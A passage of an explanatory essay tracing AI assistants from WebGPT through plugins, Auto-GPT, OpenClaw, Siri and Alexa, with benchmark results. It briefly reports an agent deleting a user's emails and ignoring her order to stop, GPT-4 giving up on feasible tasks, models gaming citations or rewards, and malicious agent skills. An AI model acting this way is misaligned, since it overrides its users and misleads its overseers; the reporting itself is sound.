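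The Reddit result is weaker evidence of quality. OpenAI tried to make the comparison fairer by removing the citations and hiring new judges with minimal instructions, but many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies. The top answer to the question about bad words, for example, only recommended a podcast.

Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to attract false answers based on common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75 percent of the time, and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. GPT-3 could score well on truth alone by declining to comment, and with one prompt it did so on 49 percent of questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT sometimes relied on a bad source, and it answered one question by stating that the power of thought can make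 a wish come true.

Citations could make this problem worse. OpenAI warned in its announcement that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence, and said there were already signs of this. Optimizing harder against a reward model can also lower the quality it is supposed to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies this effect in both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges.

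### Why it did not become a general assistant

WebGPT could have found a restaurant's opening hours but not reserved a table, because its browser could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. The limit also made it safer. Nakano and colleagues feared that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would reward it for doing so.

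The most effective part of WebGPT's method also depended on this limit. A model can research a question 64 times and keep only the best answer, but it can't book 64 tables to find the best. An assistant could still choose among several draft plans before acting, or practise on a simulated website, but on a real website it usually has to accept the result of its first attempt. Reinforcement learning doesn't require several attempts after training, but it improved WebGPT's answers much less than choosing the best of 64 did.

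Labellers could also judge WebGPT's answers more easily than they could have judged actions, because its quotes gave them most of the evidence they needed. A message such as "your table is booked" gives no such evidence, so a labeller would have to check the restaurant's records and the user's calendar. If labellers compared only the closing messages, training would favour models that sounded successful, whether or not they had booked the table.

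WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons took about 5,100 hours to produce, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and covered a single read-only tool. If labellers had also reviewed the browsing at ten seconds per action, two attempts of 100 actions each would have taken 33 minutes, and the same number of comparisons would have taken about 12,000 hours. Longer tasks would have taken proportionally more time.

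OpenAI's priorities also shifted. John Schulman, who co-led WebGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that answering questions led to follow-up questions, so the team decided to make the next version conversational. That work became ChatGPT. The team built browsing into it but later gave it less emphasis, because GPT-3.5 already had so much stored knowledge that browsing "wasn't the most interesting thing about it". That was a reasonable choice for a chatbot, but stored knowledge alone would not have let it reserve a table.

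### What later research products kept

The browsing plugin that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023 still used Bing, cited its sources and could not submit forms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists WebGPT among the plugin's inspirations. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report with citations, was the bigger change. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Another model graded its responses against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, against rubrics listing what a good response should contain.

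For deep research, OpenAI kept the browsing and the citations but no longer relied on people comparing pairs of answers to provide the reward for browsing. Deep research started from o3, which was far stronger than GPT-3 and had already gone through extensive post-training, so it cannot show that human preferences were unnecessary. It does suggest that a model with a good enough start can learn to browse without them. People still had to decide which tasks to include and what counted as a good response. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, one of the product's leaders, called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success". He also recalled that reinforcement learning researchers had been "trying to add the cherries before we had the cake" in 2015 and 2016, before there were capable pretrained models.

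OpenAI has not published its full training method, but Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) released DR Tulu, an open model for the same kind of work. It first learned by imitating trajectories from a stronger model, whereas WebGPT had imitated people. During reinforcement learning, a judge model then scored each final answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a rubric, and smaller rewards encouraged searching and accurate citations. Another model added rubric items during training to reward useful discoveries and penalise tricks such as copying search results word for word to improve the citation score. Reinforcement learning raised results by 4.4 to 14.5 points across four benchmarks, a larger contribution than it seems to have made in WebGPT.

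DR Tulu still applies its rubric scores only to the finished answer, not to the searches behind it. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge model read each page the agent opens and score how much the page adds, for each rubric item, to what the agent has already found. A search earns credit when it leads to a useful page. In the example about bad words, the visit to Babbel would have earned credit only for points missing from the earlier pages. Across four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 after supervised training, 58.2 with rewards for the final report alone, and 61.7 with credit for individual steps as well.

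Pairwise human judgements are still used, now to train models that write rubrics. Experts can write good rubrics, but writing one for every question costs too much. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes collecting human preferences between finished reports to train a model that writes the rubrics instead. WebGPT's labellers had to compare answers to thousands of particular questions, whereas developers can apply this model to questions no labeller has seen.

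## ChatGPT plugins, Auto-GPT and OpenClaw

WebGPT could only read the web. In March 2023, two projects released within about a week of each other let models act on it too. OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as OpenTable and Expedia. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released Auto-GPT, a free program that had GPT-4 issue one command after another to pursue a goal. GPT-4 was much more capable than WebGPT's model, and OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. But OpenAI closed plugins after a year, and few people found lasting uses for Auto-GPT.

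Almost three years later, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that used a loop much like Auto-GPT's, spread rapidly. The scaffold had changed less than the model, so comparing these cases gives some idea of what a better model adds.

### How ChatGPT used plugins

To offer a plugin, a company needed an API, which is an interface that lets other programs send requests to its service. It then wrote a specification of the requests its API accepted and a short manifest file describing the plugin. OpenAI's published example, a to-do list manager, had one description for people ("Manages your TODOs!") and another for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs").

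Users picked their plugins at the start of a conversation and could have up to three on at once, according to an MIT Sloan guide. ChatGPT's scaffold added those plugins' documentation to the model's prompt. The model then decided whether a request needed a plugin and, if so, called it as in the restaurant example, except that outside companies supplied the tool descriptions.

OpenAI suggested that people might use plugins to book flights or order food. Timms (2026) recalls in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that plugins mostly fetched information. Timms's company sells a newer kind of integration, so Timms has a reason to stress the contrast.

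### Why plugins and GPTs found few users

Within months, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning they did not meet a strong demand. OpenAI later asked for the article containing the remark to be removed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins*.

Rickard suggested several reasons in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (2023). GPT-4 picked the wrong plugin or could not reliably chain several calls together, and a limit of 25 messages every three hours left little room for mistakes. Rickard also doubted the idea itself, since people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with this last point in a short response of the same title. No plugin from an outside company had become a habit for him, but he used ChatGPT's browsing and code-running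 tools every day, so GPT-4 could evidently use some tools well enough to be useful.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman later told the reporter Alex Kantrowitz that "it didn't work at all because the models weren't ready," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*. His explanation matches the failures that Rickard described at the time, although it also suits OpenAI, which has newer models to sell.

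In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and, in some cases, connections to outside services. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. KnowTechie reported that OpenAI attributed the decision to users and builders adopting GPTs.

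Adoption of GPTs was modest. They accounted for 1.5 percent of desktop visits to ChatGPT's website in February 2024, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's app store draws investors and students seeking artificial aids* (2024). A report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler described an analysis of more than 36,000 GPTs. About 5 percent had 150 to 500 daily active users, and the vast majority had one or two at most. Only paying subscribers could use GPTs then, which held the numbers down, and the desktop figure excludes the mobile app. Many of the popular GPTs searched academic papers or made images, so their limited appeal is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could run errands.

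OpenAI is now retiring GPTs as well. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise customers is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. The replacements are again called plugins, and OpenAI opened a Plugin Directory for them on 9 July 2026, as Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) recorded. These plugins can combine connections to outside services with written instructions for a task, and ChatGPT uses the installed ones whenever they seem relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. The model therefore still has to choose which plugins to use, as it did in 2023, but from a longer list.

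The connections have changed more. A plugin from 2023 worked only in ChatGPT, so a company had to build something else for each other assistant it wanted to reach. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A company runs an MCP server, which sends any compatible assistant a list of tools with descriptions and carries out the calls the assistant makes. OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025 and Google followed in April, according to Lee's *How AI agents got good at using tools* (2025). Timms describes a single server that gives both ChatGPT and Claude 47 tools for a shared Gmail inbox. MCP made connections easier to build, but a model can still choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong date.

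### How Auto-GPT worked and failed

Auto-GPT gave GPT-4 much more freedom than plugins did. The user wrote a role for the agent, such as running a small business, and up to five goals. The program added a list of about twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file and starting another agent. GPT-4 then returned a block of structured text containing its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command. Auto-GPT asked the user's permission, unless the user had turned that step off, then ran the command and sent the result back to GPT-4 for the next step.

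The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, so older steps soon dropped out of the prompt. Auto-GPT's instructions told the model that its short-term memory was limited and that it should save anything important to files. The program also stored earlier results in a database and retrieved those that seemed relevant.

The agent typically failed by repeating a search because it no longer had the result, or by dividing a goal into smaller and smaller goals without completing any. These failures were also expensive, because GPT-4 cost three cents per thousand input tokens. A run of 50 steps with 6,000 input tokens each cost $9, excluding the model's output.

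### GPT-4 against people on GAIA

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested Auto-GPT and GPT-4 with plugins on questions that are tedious for people but not conceptually difficult. One question asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote it took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, which was 90. Each of the 466 questions has one short answer that a program can check, and the answers should not appear on the web in plain text. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, Level 2 roughly five to ten, and Level 3 any number.

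| GAIA, 2023 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | 6.8 |

Auto-GPT's loop added almost nothing to GPT-4's overall score when both systems' results were averaged by the number of questions at each level. Auto-GPT did better than GPT-4 alone on the easiest questions but worse on Level 2, and it took slightly longer than a person. Mialon and colleagues suspected that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings might be partly responsible.

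The plugin score is generous because the researchers chose the plugins for each question. This removed one of the problems Rickard had described, yet GPT-4 still failed 85 percent of the questions. The human score is somewhat generous too, because it comes from people who were checking the questions for ambiguity, and the researchers repaired or removed questions whose answers the checkers disagreed on. But this is not enough to explain the 77-point gap between the two scores.

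GAIA also left out actions that change something, such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, because the researchers did not want to spam real websites. Its questions require reading and clicking instead.

### GPT-4 against people on WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, avoided this problem by building working copies of several kinds of website. After looking through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, they chose an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop. Unlike the saved pages in World of Bits, these sites ran on real software with real databases, so an agent could place an order or delete a review. The researchers could then reset the sites for the next attempt.

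WebArena includes 812 tasks, such as asking a forum whether a visitor to New York needs a car. For that task, a program opens the newest post and checks that it is in the New York section and mentions "a car in NYC". The agent can use any sequence of steps to produce the post. Checking results this way made WebArena useful as a practice environment as well as a test.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41 percent of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24 percent of a sample of 170, taking 110 seconds per task on average. *WebATLAS* (2025) says that many of the tasks are impossible, and uses a cleaned set of 165. Zhou and colleagues had instead attributed half of the students' errors to misreading the request or leaving something out, such as giving a customer's name without the email address. On either explanation, a good agent could complete more than 78 percent.

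The models had no training on these websites. Zhou and colleagues gave them instructions and two worked examples in the prompt, so the results show what GPT-4 could do with a scaffold and its existing training. GPT-4's behaviour was fragile. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, and when the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if it met one, it wrongly gave up on 54.9 percent of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70 percent to 14.41 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

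GPT-4 also struggled to repeat its successes. The researchers made several versions of each task by changing the details. Of the 61 task types in which the models had some success, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. It might copy one software project correctly but fail when asked to copy all of Facebook's, although a person who can do the first can usually do the second with enough patience.

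### How far the scores had moved by 2025

Researchers have since run later agents on the same tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran different models in the same scaffold on 165 GAIA questions. GPT-4.1 answered 49.7 percent correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8 percent, with nobody choosing tools for either model. In a second scaffold, GPT-4.1 scored almost the same, 50.3 percent. The model seems to have mattered more than the scaffold here, although both scaffolds were much newer than Auto-GPT.

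Results on WebArena, however, suggest that a good part of the gap in 2023 came from how developers were using GPT-4. *WebOperator* (2025) collects results for many agents, including two that used GPT-4 itself. One completed 15.0 percent of the tasks, close to the original score. The other, Agent Workflow Memory, completed 35.5 percent. It extracts reusable routines from earlier attempts, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues had recommended. An agent using the slightly newer GPT-4 Turbo reached 45.7 percent. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI had trained for the work, reached 58.1 percent in January 2025.

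All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores show the improvement up to 2025 but understate what current models can do. The tests also don't measure the cost of mistakes, since no one can lose money on WebArena's copy of a shop.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it twice in January 2026, the first time because Anthropic thought the name was too close to Claude. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The user chooses the model. The project's documentation recommended Claude Opus 4.5, in part because it handled long contexts well.

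When a message arrives, OpenClaw sends the model the conversation, the tool descriptions and text files with notes about the user and earlier work. The model replies with tool calls, OpenClaw runs them, and this repeats until the model writes an ordinary message. The tools can change files, run commands and control a browser. OpenClaw also prompts the model at regular intervals, by default every half hour, to check whether anything needs doing.

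Auto-GPT had most of these parts. OpenClaw's core is in some ways simpler. It uses Pi, a small coding agent by Mario Zechner with four basic tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. Unlike Auto-GPT, it does not make the model write a plan and a self-criticism at every step. The biggest practical difference may be that OpenClaw's users can send corrections from a messaging app on their phones while it works, whereas Auto-GPT's users had to sit at a terminal and approve commands.

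People had OpenClaw sort email, manage calendars and check them in for flights. AJ Stuyvenberg, a software engineer, had it email car dealers and use their competing offers to negotiate, and reported a discount of $4,200. Steinberger said that by the end of January the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and had attracted two million visitors in a week. Auto-GPT had also passed 100,000 stars within weeks of its release, so stars are better evidence of curiosity than of continued use. Accounts of finished errands set OpenClaw apart, though they came mostly from enthusiasts.

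OpenClaw also caused serious security problems. Users could extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public directory. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341 were malicious, many of them designed to steal passwords. A separate flaw, which Steinberger's team fixed, let an attacker take over a user's installation if the user clicked on a link.

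Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarise the conversation to fit it into the model's context window, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Auto-GPT had lost track of its earlier steps in a similar way, but it rarely got far enough to do this much damage.

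One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. By that standard, it was not yet viable for ordinary users. But unlike Auto-GPT, it was useful to technically skilled people who accepted the risk.

### Why a similar loop worked better

Willison found that coding agents became good enough for real work in November 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of the year on reinforcement learning, according to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (sahilds1, 2026). OpenClaw began that same month and benefited directly, because it does much of its work by writing and running commands. Willison (2026) described models that had improved only incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line". Incremental gains produce such a threshold when success rates multiply over many steps.

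METR's time horizons put numbers on the improvement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$ the expression in brackets is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 one of nearly five hours. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

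An assistant that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough to manage someone's inbox. By Ord's original one-seventieth rule, GPT-4 was 99 percent reliable only on tasks of four seconds, Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks of about four minutes, and the best public models of November 2026 on tasks of 23 minutes. These figures are only a rough guide, because Ord has since dropped the assumption behind the rule and METR's tasks are largely software tasks, which differ from errands that depend on a user's tastes. Still, they fit what happened. GPT-4's four seconds were too short for any errand, while Claude Opus 4.5 could complete a simple one, though longer errands would regularly go wrong.

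### What else changed along with the model

Too many things changed between Auto-GPT and OpenClaw for the comparison to isolate a cause.

| | GPT-4, standard version | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | November 2025 |
| Context | about 8,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Price per million input tokens | $30 | $5 |
| Trained to reason at length before acting | No | Yes |
| METR time horizon | about 5 minutes | nearly 5 hours |

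Price is probably the least important of these for accuracy. Mialon and colleagues paid for Auto-GPT's attempts themselves, and it still failed 95 percent of GAIA. Lower prices let an agent check its work and try again, and they determine whether a person will leave one running all day. Context matters more, because an agent that cannot keep its earlier steps in context will repeat them. But GPT-4 also failed on short tasks that fit easily in its context window.

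Reasoning is harder to rule out as an explanation. In one of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* scaffolds, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, answered 58.2 percent of GAIA's questions correctly at its low reasoning setting, compared with 49.7 percent for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI released both models in April 2025, and each run cost about $74. This suggests reasoning helps even without a larger model or a bigger budget. However, OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o4-mini when to use tools, so its lead could come from either kind of training.

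The scaffolds improved too. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits Claude Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", Anthropic's scaffold for programming, without dividing the credit between them. By 2025, according to TechTalks, companies were training all their leading models for agentic tasks. They could also design models and scaffolds to suit each other.

The failures of 2023 are better evidence on the claim about human preferences than OpenClaw's success is. GPT-4 was a capable pretrained model with extensive RLHF, and plugins gave it tools and access to ChatGPT's paying users, but it still did not make a decent assistant. Training a model to give answers that people prefer was therefore not enough to make it act reliably. Experiments that train one base model with and without agentic data could test whether training it to act would have been enough without the longer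 context and the reasoning.

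## Siri and Alexa, which already had users and app connections

In 2023, OpenAI had a capable model but had to persuade other companies to connect their services to it. Apple and Amazon already had users and connections to other companies' apps. Siri had been on the iPhone since 2011 and Alexa in people's homes since 2014. Both could play music, switch on lights and pass requests to those apps, and both received an enormous number of spoken requests every day. If an agentic assistant mainly needed users, voice data and connections, Apple and Amazon should have had one first.

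Amazon and Apple each demonstrated a much better assistant long before they could release one. Amazon took 18 months to reach its first customers after its September 2023 demonstration, and Apple took 27 months after its demonstration in June 2024.

### How the older assistants worked

Siri and Alexa originally turned speech into text and then treated the text as a form to fill in. A classifier chose the user's intent from a fixed list $I$ by finding the most probable one given the words $u$:

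$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in I} P(i \mid u).$$

A second model picked out the details, called slots. In "book a table for four on Friday at seven", the intent is to book a table, and the slots are a party of four, Friday and 19:00. The restaurant is missing, so the assistant asks a question that an engineer wrote in advance. Once every required slot has a value, ordinary code sends the booking.

The original Siri app, which came out in 2010 before Apple bought its maker, could reserve tables through OpenTable in much this way. The method is fast and predictable, because the software can do only what is on its list. Amazon let other companies extend Alexa's list with "skills". A developer named the intents, supplied sample sentences with gaps for the slots, and wrote the code to handle each intent. Alexa had more than 100,000 skills by 2019, but users generally had to remember a skill's name to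 use it.

A filled-in form looks a lot like a tool call, since both consist of a name and some fields. But a slot-filling assistant needs a script for what happens next, such as when the restaurant has tables only at 18:15 and 20:30. An engineer could write that script, but the form has no slot for a condition like "take the earlier one unless Anna's train gets in after six". To follow that instruction, the assistant has to find Anna's message, look up the train, compare two times and choose a table.

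Engineers also could not write a script for every such request. An assistant with $k$ actions has $k^n$ possible sequences of $n$ steps, so 200 actions give 8 million three-step sequences. Most are useless, but each useful one needs code that passes the result of one action to the next. A language model in an agent loop needs no such script, because it chooses each action after reading the previous result.

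The old design also limited what the companies could learn from their users. A typical record paired one sentence with one command, and people soon stop asking for things an assistant can't do. Facebook's M had far fewer users, but its records were closer to the data an agent needs because they covered whole errands.

### What Apple showed, and why it was late

In Apple's June 2024 presentation, an employee asked Siri when her mother's flight would land. Siri found the flight in an email and checked its current arrival time, then found the lunch plans in a message and worked out how long the drive would take. *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) includes another example, which Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, gave to Ulanoff. A user might ask for the podcast that a colleague had sent, and Siri would look through messages and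 email, then perhaps play it.

This needed an index of the user's personal content and a way to operate apps. To operate apps, Apple relied on app intents, actions that a developer declares in an app's code, each with a name and a set of fields. Apple supplied templates for more than 100 common actions in areas such as mail and photos, and trained its models on them. Using a familiar template was easier for a model than working from an unfamiliar tool description, but the templates covered fewer actions.

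Apple promoted the features in television commercials for the iPhone 16, then announced in March 2025 that they would be late. Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple had worked on two designs. The first was running before the presentation, and Apple expected to release it by December 2024 or, failing that, the following spring. Engineers spent months improving it across more app intents, but its limitations kept it below the quality Apple wanted. They then moved to the second design, which he described as extending the first across all of Siri.

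The first design had in effect split Siri in two. Older code still handled jobs such as setting alarms, while new code handled requests that drew on personal data. A request to set an alarm for two hours before the mother's flight lands would have needed both.

Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, was blunter with his staff, in remarks that Bloomberg obtained and The Edge Malaysia reprinted in *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). He said the new features worked properly between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time, so someone making five requests a day would have had between one and two failures on average. Walker also blamed the decision to advertise features that were not ready, and said other Apple projects might now be more urgent. He thought competitors might have released software in this state "or worse".

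Bloomberg had reported that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" at the time of the presentation, while Federighi said the software worked. Both could be right, since the software had to work only once to be filmed.

Writing in Fortune as Apple changed Siri's leadership, Nusca (2025) argued that the company had long ago misjudged how big AI would become and how fast. According to MacDailyNews (2025), internal data described to Bloomberg Businessweek indicated that Apple's technology was years behind. These accounts are compatible, since a late start and divided priorities would explain the weak models, which would in turn explain why months of engineering could not fix the first design.

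### Apple had to collect examples of tool use

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a technical report Apple published in July 2025, calls collecting tool-use data "a significant challenge" because it involves conversations of several turns and software that has to run. To collect this data, Apple built a platform where a paid annotator types a request and a model attempts it, using working tools and realistic databases. The annotator sees every tool call and result, and can correct any step and let the model continue from there.

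In the restaurant example, the model might reserve 18:15 but write 19:00 in the calendar. The annotator would go back to the calendar call, the platform would restore the calendar to its earlier state, and the annotator would correct the time. The finished record is a tree, with the correct trajectory as its trunk and the abandoned attempts as branches. Apple's researchers describe the trunk as material for supervised training. The branches could also serve as preference comparisons of single actions, much like the corrections M's trainers made.

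By then Apple already used RLHF to improve qualities such as helpfulness and instruction following, although its graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of the comparisons. Apple still needed separate data to teach its models how to act.

Apple states that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions with its products. This protects privacy but gives up an advantage that outsiders often assume Apple has. Records of people setting timers, however, would have helped little in training a model to plan a trip. Apple has not disclosed how many trajectories its annotators produced, so it is hard to judge how much of the delay came from a shortage of them.

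### Why app access was not enough

Apple controls the operating system, so it can give Siri structured information about apps, an advantage its rivals lack. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information helps. They built 26 iPhone apps with consistent data for a fictional user, Jordan Avery, so a food order also appeared as a bank charge and an emailed receipt. The 133 tasks included reserving an outdoor table for two, and ordering a car for Jordan's usual commute after working out what it was.

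Each model attempted the tasks twice, once with only screenshots and once with screenshots and a list of the buttons and fields on the screen. With the list, most models could also press a button by name or open an app directly.

| Tasks completed | Screenshots only | With structured access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% |
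| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% |

With screenshots alone, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Structured access nearly doubled Opus's score but cut Mini's by more than a third. In one task, Opus had to order food and then post an update in a team chat. Using screenshots, it got stuck on a small payment control and ran out of steps, but with structured access it finished both parts in 22 steps.

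The comparison is an imperfect guide to Siri, because an app intent can run an action without going through the screen, unlike a list of buttons. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 Mini to grade the attempts, and it agreed with human graders on 89 percent of the ones they checked. Still, the results suggest why Apple's position in 2024 was weaker than it looked. Good access to apps is of limited use to a model that can't plan with it, and Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters, though larger models on its servers could help. Even Opus completed only 36.7 percent of the tasks that involved several apps.

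### Siri with Google's models

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next Apple models would be based on Gemini, Google's family of models. Apple said it had evaluated Google's technology and found it the most capable foundation for them. In June it described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The strongest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tool use, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

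*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Apple's new models as distilled from Gemini, meaning Apple trained them to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Federighi stressed that Apple uses neither the Gemini models that Google offers its own customers nor Google's code on the device, according to remarks collected in *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026). Apple also trained the new models with supervised examples and several stages of reinforcement learning, but did not say how much of either concerned actions.

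The result, Siri AI, came out on 14 September 2026, according to Apple's newsroom. An "orchestrator" connects the model to the index of personal content and to a set of app actions. Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, draft a message, or edit photos and share them. Apple (2026) released it as an English-language beta, said it would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and withheld it from China while dealing with regulators there.

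The writer Federico Viticci used the test version every day for a month. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026), he called it a dramatically better Siri for the usual Siri requests, but he would not call it an agent. He complained that it lacked support for other companies' apps and that its models felt two years old. In his September review of iOS 27, he still rated the models below the competition, but he called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" and thought no rival could match its access to the phone and the user's data.

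A forthcoming update, iOS 27.3, lays the groundwork for Siri to book a restaurant table or a car through outside apps, according to *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The original Siri app could reserve a table 16 years earlier, but the new version should handle unscripted requests better.

The same report quotes job listings that Apple posted in November 2026 for a separate agent that would "use a computer the way a capable person does". It would browse the web, work across apps, run commands and write code. Development is at an early stage, and the agent could be released at the end of 2027. The test version of macOS 27.3 makes ChatGPT users go through 14 steps, up from four, before the app can control their Mac. Apple says the change protects customers, while some AI companies see it as a way to slow them down.

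Model quality probably held Siri back the most. Apple already had the devices, the app connections and the personal data, but it went to a competitor for the model. Apple also replaced Siri's design and leadership in the same period, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effects of those changes. Better models have not been enough to make Siri an agent, and the job listings suggest that Apple regards that as a further project, with its own work on permissions and on controlling a computer.

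### Why Amazon needed so long

Amazon demonstrated an Alexa built on its own language model in September 2023. In June 2024, former employees told Fortune that the project lacked data and chips. One said the model was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. For later training, the team had about a million examples, only half of them high quality, while Meta had 10 million. Amazon replied that these details were out of date and that it had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

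Mihail Eric, a former Alexa machine learning scientist, blamed the organisation in an account he published that same month. He wrote that getting permission to use internal data could take weeks, and that the data was often badly labelled. He also described separate teams working on nearly the same problem and researchers running experiments with too little computing power. His account explains how Amazon could have so many recordings and still be short of training data, because its own scientists could not readily use much of what it owned. The account covers a period before ChatGPT, so it can't explain decisions made in 2024.

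Speed was a separate obstacle. Reuters reported in August 2024 that early versions of the new Alexa, which used Amazon's own models, sometimes took six or seven seconds to reply, and that Amazon had turned to Anthropic's Claude because it performed better. A slot-filling assistant needs only one quick classification to switch on a lamp, while an agent loop usually runs a large model twice for the same job, which would take three seconds if each run took a second and a half.

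Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that invented answers had to be "close to zero". He said the services connected to Alexa received billions of requests a week. At one billion requests, even a 99.9 percent success rate would leave a million failures a week. Amazon's users and connections, which should have been an advantage, therefore also raised the standard a replacement had to meet.

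### How Alexa+ divides the work

Amazon announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025. It uses several models, including Amazon's Nova models and Claude, and software chooses a suitable one for each request. Amazon also grouped its tools into "experts", each of which combines the instructions, connections and software for one kind of task, such as controlling a smart home or making reservations.

For the restaurant, Alexa+ would pick the reservations expert and call OpenTable through it. This gives the model fewer tools to choose from. Having too many had been a problem with ChatGPT's plugins. If a business offered no connection, Amazon planned for Alexa+ to use the business's website. In Amazon's example, the assistant would search Thumbtack, a site for hiring tradespeople, for someone to fix an oven, then sign in, arrange the repair and report back.

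The first customers in the United States got access to Alexa+ at the end of March 2025, without some of the features Amazon had shown. Amazon widened access slowly and opened it to everyone in the country in February 2026. Alexa+ reached browsers in the UK in July, as Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+ is free with a Prime membership and that members can use it on Echo speakers, tablets, the app and the web.

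### What users gained and lost

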